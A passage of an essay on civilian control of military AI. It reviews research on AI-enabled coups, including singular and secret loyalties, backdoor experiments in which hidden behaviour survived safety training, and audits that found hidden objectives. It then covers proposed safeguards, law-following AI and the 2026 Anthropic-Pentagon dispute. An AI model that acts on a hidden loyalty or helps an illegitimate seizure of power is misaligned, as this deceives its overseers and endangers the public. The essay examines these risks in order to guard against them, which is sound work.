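Each of these rules relies on a person who could refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when machines replace that person. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. One of the paper's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the affair did Nixon great political damage. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI could remove this check.

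One is singular loyalty, meaning AI that openly puts obedience to one leader or a small group above the law. They don't expect this by default, since legislators and the public will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state can argue that machines in the armed forces should obey the commander in chief, and in a crisis few people will want to delay deployment to dispute that. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers whose developers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority. Rivalry adds to the pressure for speed. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, as Lee (2026) reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

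In Huntington's terms, singular loyalty to a ruler is an extreme form of subjective control, but without the loss of fighting strength he expected from it. A machine can be both loyal and capable, so a ruler who wants a personal army no longer has to accept a weaker one.

A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems do most of the company's research, a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach the armed forces. Conspirators who use copies of a model also avoid the risk of exposure that comes with recruiting each additional person. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without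 anyone noticing, but they expected it to become easier. In experiments on a related danger, Anthropic researchers planted hidden behaviour in models and found that it survived safety training.

The last risk factor is exclusive access. Someone planning to seize power normally needs strategists, engineers and lawyers, any of whom may reveal the plan. If only a few executives or officials control the most capable AI, they can do without these people, and nobody else has tools good enough to catch them. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to find.

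All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in early 2025, and singular and secret loyalties become dangerous only once such systems have replaced people in armies and governments. That replacement has begun on a small scale, though an army without soldiers is still a long way off. The record of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes a *New York Times* article from August 2026 about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while guided by AI alone.

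### Twenty people or one model

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on having many people. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people, all of whom must comply, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. The chance that all of them comply is

*0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12*,

or about 12 per cent. If copies of one model fill all 20 roles, and the model refuses this kind of order with the same probability, there is in effect one decision instead of 20. The chance of full compliance is then 90 per cent.

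The first figure overstates how likely people are to resist, because they don't decide independently. Officers in a coup watch one another, and someone who expects it to succeed has little wish to be the only one who resisted. Davidson and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, note that coups often succeed by creating an impression that success is inevitable. Suppose that half the time the coup looks unstoppable and each person refuses with probability 0.01, and half the time it looks shaky and each refuses with probability 0.19. The average is still 0.1, but all 20 now comply about 42 per cent of the time. A leader may also be able to replace those who refuse, as Nixon did.

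Copies of a model are not necessarily worse than people at refusing illegal orders. If training made a model refuse them 99 per cent of the time, the chance of every copy complying would fall to 1 per cent, well below the figure for the 20 independent humans. But every copy's refusal would then depend on the same disposition, which somebody could have misjudged or tampered with. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, observes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that, unlike one soldier's bad day, a flaw in a shared model can affect a thousand copies.

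Several of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose are meant to restore the larger number of independent decisions to obey. They want the armed forces to buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI developers. If five independent models each filled four of the 20 roles, the chance of full compliance would fall from 90 to 59 per cent. They also want no single person to control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to work through people. Alternatively, large groups of machines could be limited to orders that several officials had approved, and a court might have a veto.

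More tentatively, they suggest banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection. The ban is meant to preserve officers' dislike of such work, which Finer noticed.

Other safeguards concern the machines themselves, such as an off-switch that does not depend on the neural network, and audits for hidden loyalties. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditing teams that could see a model's training data found the hidden objective researchers had given it, while a team without that access did not. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but reply that some, such as companies' contract terms, can be removed only with the consent of others, and that many people seize power only when it is easy. Divided command seems the sturdiest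 of their proposals, because it works even if nobody can tell what a model's loyalties are. But it also slows the machines down, and armies want autonomous weapons largely for their speed.

### The commander, the law and the power to refuse

Dividing command does not settle what a machine should do if it receives an unlawful order. The simplest rule is that it obeys its commander. Nichols argues that the commander must be responsible for every risk, because an AI agent "has no career to end" and cannot legally have a guilty mind. He reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons so that the weapons "respect the chain of command".

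Microsoft has taken a related position for its own models, though not specifically for weapons. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, describes a September 2026 draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

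Human control protects well against a machine with aims of its own, but much less well against a person who misuses his authority. The American chain of command ends with the president and does not include Congress. In Grant's position, machines built to follow only the chain of command would have obeyed President Johnson over Congress.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents, systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, to obey human laws, which would put the law above the commander. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, identifies its central innovation as a legal status that would give agents duties without the rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify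 that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before entrusting them with government power. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to objective control, because such an agent would serve only whoever lawfully governs.

The law is least clear during a coup, when rival authorities each claim to be acting lawfully. Huntington told officers in doubt to turn to the courts or the law, but Davidson and colleagues find a danger in each way a machine could decide whom to obey. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain too much power. If it always defers to a court, the judges could stage a coup, whereas human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to be the government. If it relies on its own reading of the rules, someone may find a loophole. A machine also has less information than a person about its surroundings, so a plotter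 can more easily deceive it about events. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step.

Anthropic goes beyond the law in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its model Claude should behave and why. It asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic reasons that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude's refusal to be a check on them, as people's refusal used to be. To judge legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether someone gains power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly.

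Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not deceive or sabotage the people in charge, or resist being shut down. For now Anthropic also tells it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, whereas Davidson and colleagues want systems configured to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one, so it might not govern a model built for the armed forces.

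Critics object that a machine able to refuse orders is a check on elected government that no voter approved. Representative John McGuire raised a version of this objection at a congressional roundtable in April 2026, where he worried that a model's conclusions about "moral" behaviour could stop American forces from taking lethal action, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on the website of Representative Min's office. An officer who refuses an order may face a court martial, and another officer can take over. A model faces no penalty for refusing, and if it runs throughout the force, its refusal can disarm the whole force at once. Schake did not want even human officers to choose which orders to follow, and the case for letting a company's software choose is weaker still.

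The objection is persuasive against a machine with broad moral discretion. It has much less force if the machine refuses only a short list of orders set by a legislature, such as orders to arrest its members or to fire on peaceful protesters. If Congress enacts the list, a machine that refuses is carrying out a civilian decision, much as an officer does when he rejects a plainly illegal order. As long as the machine refuses without sabotage, the government can still turn to human soldiers, who can decide for themselves whether to obey. H.R. 9729 regulates the people who use military AI but does not specify which orders the AI should reject.

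### Training a model and educating an officer

A list of orders that a machine must refuse is useful only if the machine follows it in situations that its writers did not foresee. Huntington relied on professional education to solve the same problem with officers. Training might do something similar for AI, but this is an analogy. The research on training models does not compare them with officers, though it is relevant to whether teaching models reasons works better than drilling them in responses.

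*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a very different task from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on it but not its results in separate audits. Huntington similarly wanted officers to have an ethic, not just a set of drilled responses.

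More recent evidence is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A constitutional crisis would be very different from ordinary training material. Kutasov and colleagues show that some lessons carry over to unfamiliar cases, but that does not justify relying on them in a crisis that may arise once in a century and that nobody can rehearse realistically.

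Studies of coups suggest that officers' education also has a mixed record. Researchers can at least test a model on thousands of invented orders before anyone gives it a weapon, which no academy can do with a cadet. But an officer whose professional ethic lapses may still obey, because he could lose his career, be reported by colleagues or face a court martial. Feaver's penalty has no obvious equivalent for a model. Civilians can retrain or withdraw it, but nothing in the evidence suggests that the prospect would keep it loyal, so the penalties have to fall on the people who build, buy and command it.

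## When companies supply the military's AI: who answers to whom

Most people who build military AI work for private companies. They take no officer's oath, and their employers choose which customers to serve and on what terms. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went to court over how far that freedom extends.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it reached similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. Anthropic's contract terms included usage restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms were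 looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent the winter trading drafts by email.

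On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

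Amodei refused on 26 February. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

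OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The published limit on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen part of the limit by changing its own policy. In a message to staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Anthropic apologised for the message after it leaked.

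### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under a 2010 procurement law was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had announced his conclusion on a Friday, and Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying it the following Monday.

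The undisputed facts matter more for civilian control than the legal conclusions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Michael first told the court that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and said that Anthropic might poison a future version. This is close to the fear of a secret loyalty, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model and said the difference was its lack of trust in Anthropic.

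Anthropic lost one argument in California, where Lin held that it had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports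 that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The different statutes do not fully explain the different rulings, because the D.C. Circuit also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that Lin accepted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that it probably would, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect after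 the appeals court's decision, bars the wider boycott of the company.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth holds that the executive decides how to use force within the law and that a supplier has no say. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his memo, Michael objected to terms that would bind the Pentagon more tightly than the law does. He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in operations, apparently because Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the case more moderately. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

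Much of this argument is sound. Nobody elected Amodei, and a general who had to call a company for permission during a battle would be answering to the wrong people. The weak point is the phrase "within the law". Officials often interpret the law themselves, in secret, and where Congress has not legislated, "any lawful use" can mean any use they choose. Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the fate of the armed forces. His statement leaves out Congress, which Huntington counted as the officers' other civilian master.

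Anthropic agrees that private companies should not make military decisions, but it claims a right to decline to provide a service. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it supported all lawful national-security uses with two exceptions, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address".

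Huntington's test of who is more competent to judge gives different results for these reasons. The developer knows better than a minister how its model fails, so its warning about weapons resembles the professional advice that officers owe to civilians. How much surveillance Americans should accept is a political question, on which a company's opinion has no special standing. Huntington's officer must obey after giving his advice, but a company that has not yet signed a contract has no such duty. A manufacturer can refuse to make a weapon without reducing the government's authority, provided that the government can use another supplier.

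Others want Congress to decide. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for limits in the annual defence authorisation act, the law that sets military policy each year. The technology writers Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier also want limits set by law rather than by officials or executives. Having Congress decide fits the definition of civilian control best. A statute would apply to every supplier and outlast a change of defence secretary or chief executive.

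Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report yearly, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The same act states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. None of these provisions bans an autonomous weapon or limits AI analysis of Americans' data.

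H.R. 9729, the House bill on human judgement in targeting, would go further. The authorisation act for fiscal 2027 might too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved rules on both subjects. By 15 October, the full House had passed one version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Until Congress enacts such limits, the argument for letting Congress decide does not settle what a supplier should do when a customer asks for something the law has not addressed.

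Lin's ruling offers a workable rule in the meantime. The company may refuse, and the government may take its business elsewhere but may not punish the company for criticising it. Truman could punish MacArthur for speaking out, but a company has speech rights that a serving general gives up. Congress also needs to hear from the people who know how the models fail, and they will say less if their employer could lose its other customers over criticism. Anthropic told the court that the boycott could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

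### Whether Huntington's bargain fits companies

AI companies plainly have the expertise that Huntington required of a profession, but their responsibility to society is harder to establish. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but the company chooses that purpose itself. By the standard Huntington applied to mercenaries, a firm that turns down some profitable uses looks more professional than one that accepts them all. But in turning them down, the firm also judges the ends for which the state uses force, which Huntington's professional must not do.

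The companies have no common discipline. They share no licence, schools or body that can expel a member, and they compete for the same contracts. OpenAI's quick agreement shows that one firm's standard does not bind the next. Officers who refused an order as unprofessional could at least appeal to a code that their replacements had also learned.

In June 2025 the US Army tried to bring some of this expertise inside the military profession by commissioning four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The four were to advise the Army part-time while keeping their civilian jobs.

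The Army also commissions doctors and lawyers directly, and in 1942 it made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up war production. But Knudsen had left the company first. Officers normally take well over a decade to reach lieutenant colonel, and Huntington thought the shared life of those years formed their ethic. An oath and a short course cannot form it. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all have military business or want it, so an executive commissioned while still working for one of them has two clients, and the Army has to rely on conflict-of-interest rules where Huntington relied on character. The oath also binds only the person who takes it, so Weil's commission did not place OpenAI under military discipline.

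Kruck and Johansen (2025) describe a trade-off between suppliers' competence and the state's control over them. A government that wants the best models has to deal with the few companies able to build them, and the more it needs a company, the less credible its threat to leave becomes. It can keep more control by building its own models or insisting on obedient suppliers, but the models may be worse. Without a profession of AI developers, the state again faces the choice between strength and control that Huntington hoped to remove.

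### Power outside the armed forces

Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University (not the Brooks who described the paradoxes of Huntington's norms), argued more broadly in the fall of 2025 that the military no longer has a near-monopoly on the means of mass coercion. If she is right, a country could have perfectly obedient officers and still lose control of force, because people outside the chain of command would own some of those means.

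One of her examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, on which Ukraine's forces have depended since 2022. Musk refused a request to activate coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson. Isaacson's 2023 biography had said that Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage there during the attack, but Isaacson later said it had never been on. But in July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in late September 2022, in areas including part of the Kherson region, while Ukraine was attacking there. Soldiers lost contact with their drones, and a planned encirclement failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

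Even the corrected Crimea story supports part of Rosa Brooks's argument, since Musk, a businessman, decided whether an ally of the United States could carry out an attack. But he could only block a Ukrainian operation, because he had no troops to mount his own. A company that could direct armed machines itself would be a much closer rival to an army, and the Starlink case doesn't show that such a company exists.

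Huntington's theory still applies to officers, who command nearly all the organised violence a state can use. But it no longer covers everyone whose cooperation the state needs to use that violence, because some of them now work for the companies that supply the military's AI. Like officers, these civilians are both necessary and potentially dangerous to the state, which must find a way to keep them obedient. Huntington proposed giving officers professional autonomy in return for obedience, but he offered no similar arrangement for civilians.

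### Several suppliers, replaceable models and open contracts

Buying from several companies protects against dependence on one, but it works less well against a government that wants to misuse AI. Davidson and colleagues' case for several developers assumes a plot that needs all of their models, but in procurement the government needs only one willing seller. If four companies each independently had an even chance of refusing a particular use, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and the government would find a supplier in the other 94 per cent. Hegseth made a similar point when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

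The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how replaceable a model is. The order to remove Claude allowed 180 days, which ran out in early September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work by October. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that about 90 per cent had already been moved, according to the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Half a year is quick for replacing a military system, though it would be very slow during a battle. The figures come from the Pentagon, which wanted to show it could manage without Claude, and they don't show whether the replacements work as well.

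How a model is delivered may matter more than how many companies supply it. The Pentagon could keep using its copies of Claude during the move because Anthropic had no access to them, whereas a Starlink customer loses service when the operator cuts it. OpenAI said that it would supply its models only through the cloud and run its own safety systems there. That would give it more practical control than Anthropic had, even though Anthropic's contract was stricter. According to Constantin, a presidential memo of June 2026 bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. The rule addresses the risk that a supplier will cut off service, but it does not cover what officials may do with the model. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw may also have to wait for permission to fix it.

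Neither remedy helps Congress unless it can find out what the executive has bought and on what terms. The public record is poor. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The 2010 law requires the defence secretary to explain a supply-chain designation to congressional committees. Hegseth wrote to them, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that his letters did not describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

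Congress could require the Pentagon to send congressional committees the usage terms of every major AI contract, including classified ones, and to report when it drops a restriction or asks a supplier to waive one. This rule would cost little and would not delay any weapon. If it had existed in the autumn of 2025, legislators could have debated surveillance and autonomous weapons months before Hegseth gave Amodei three days to decide.
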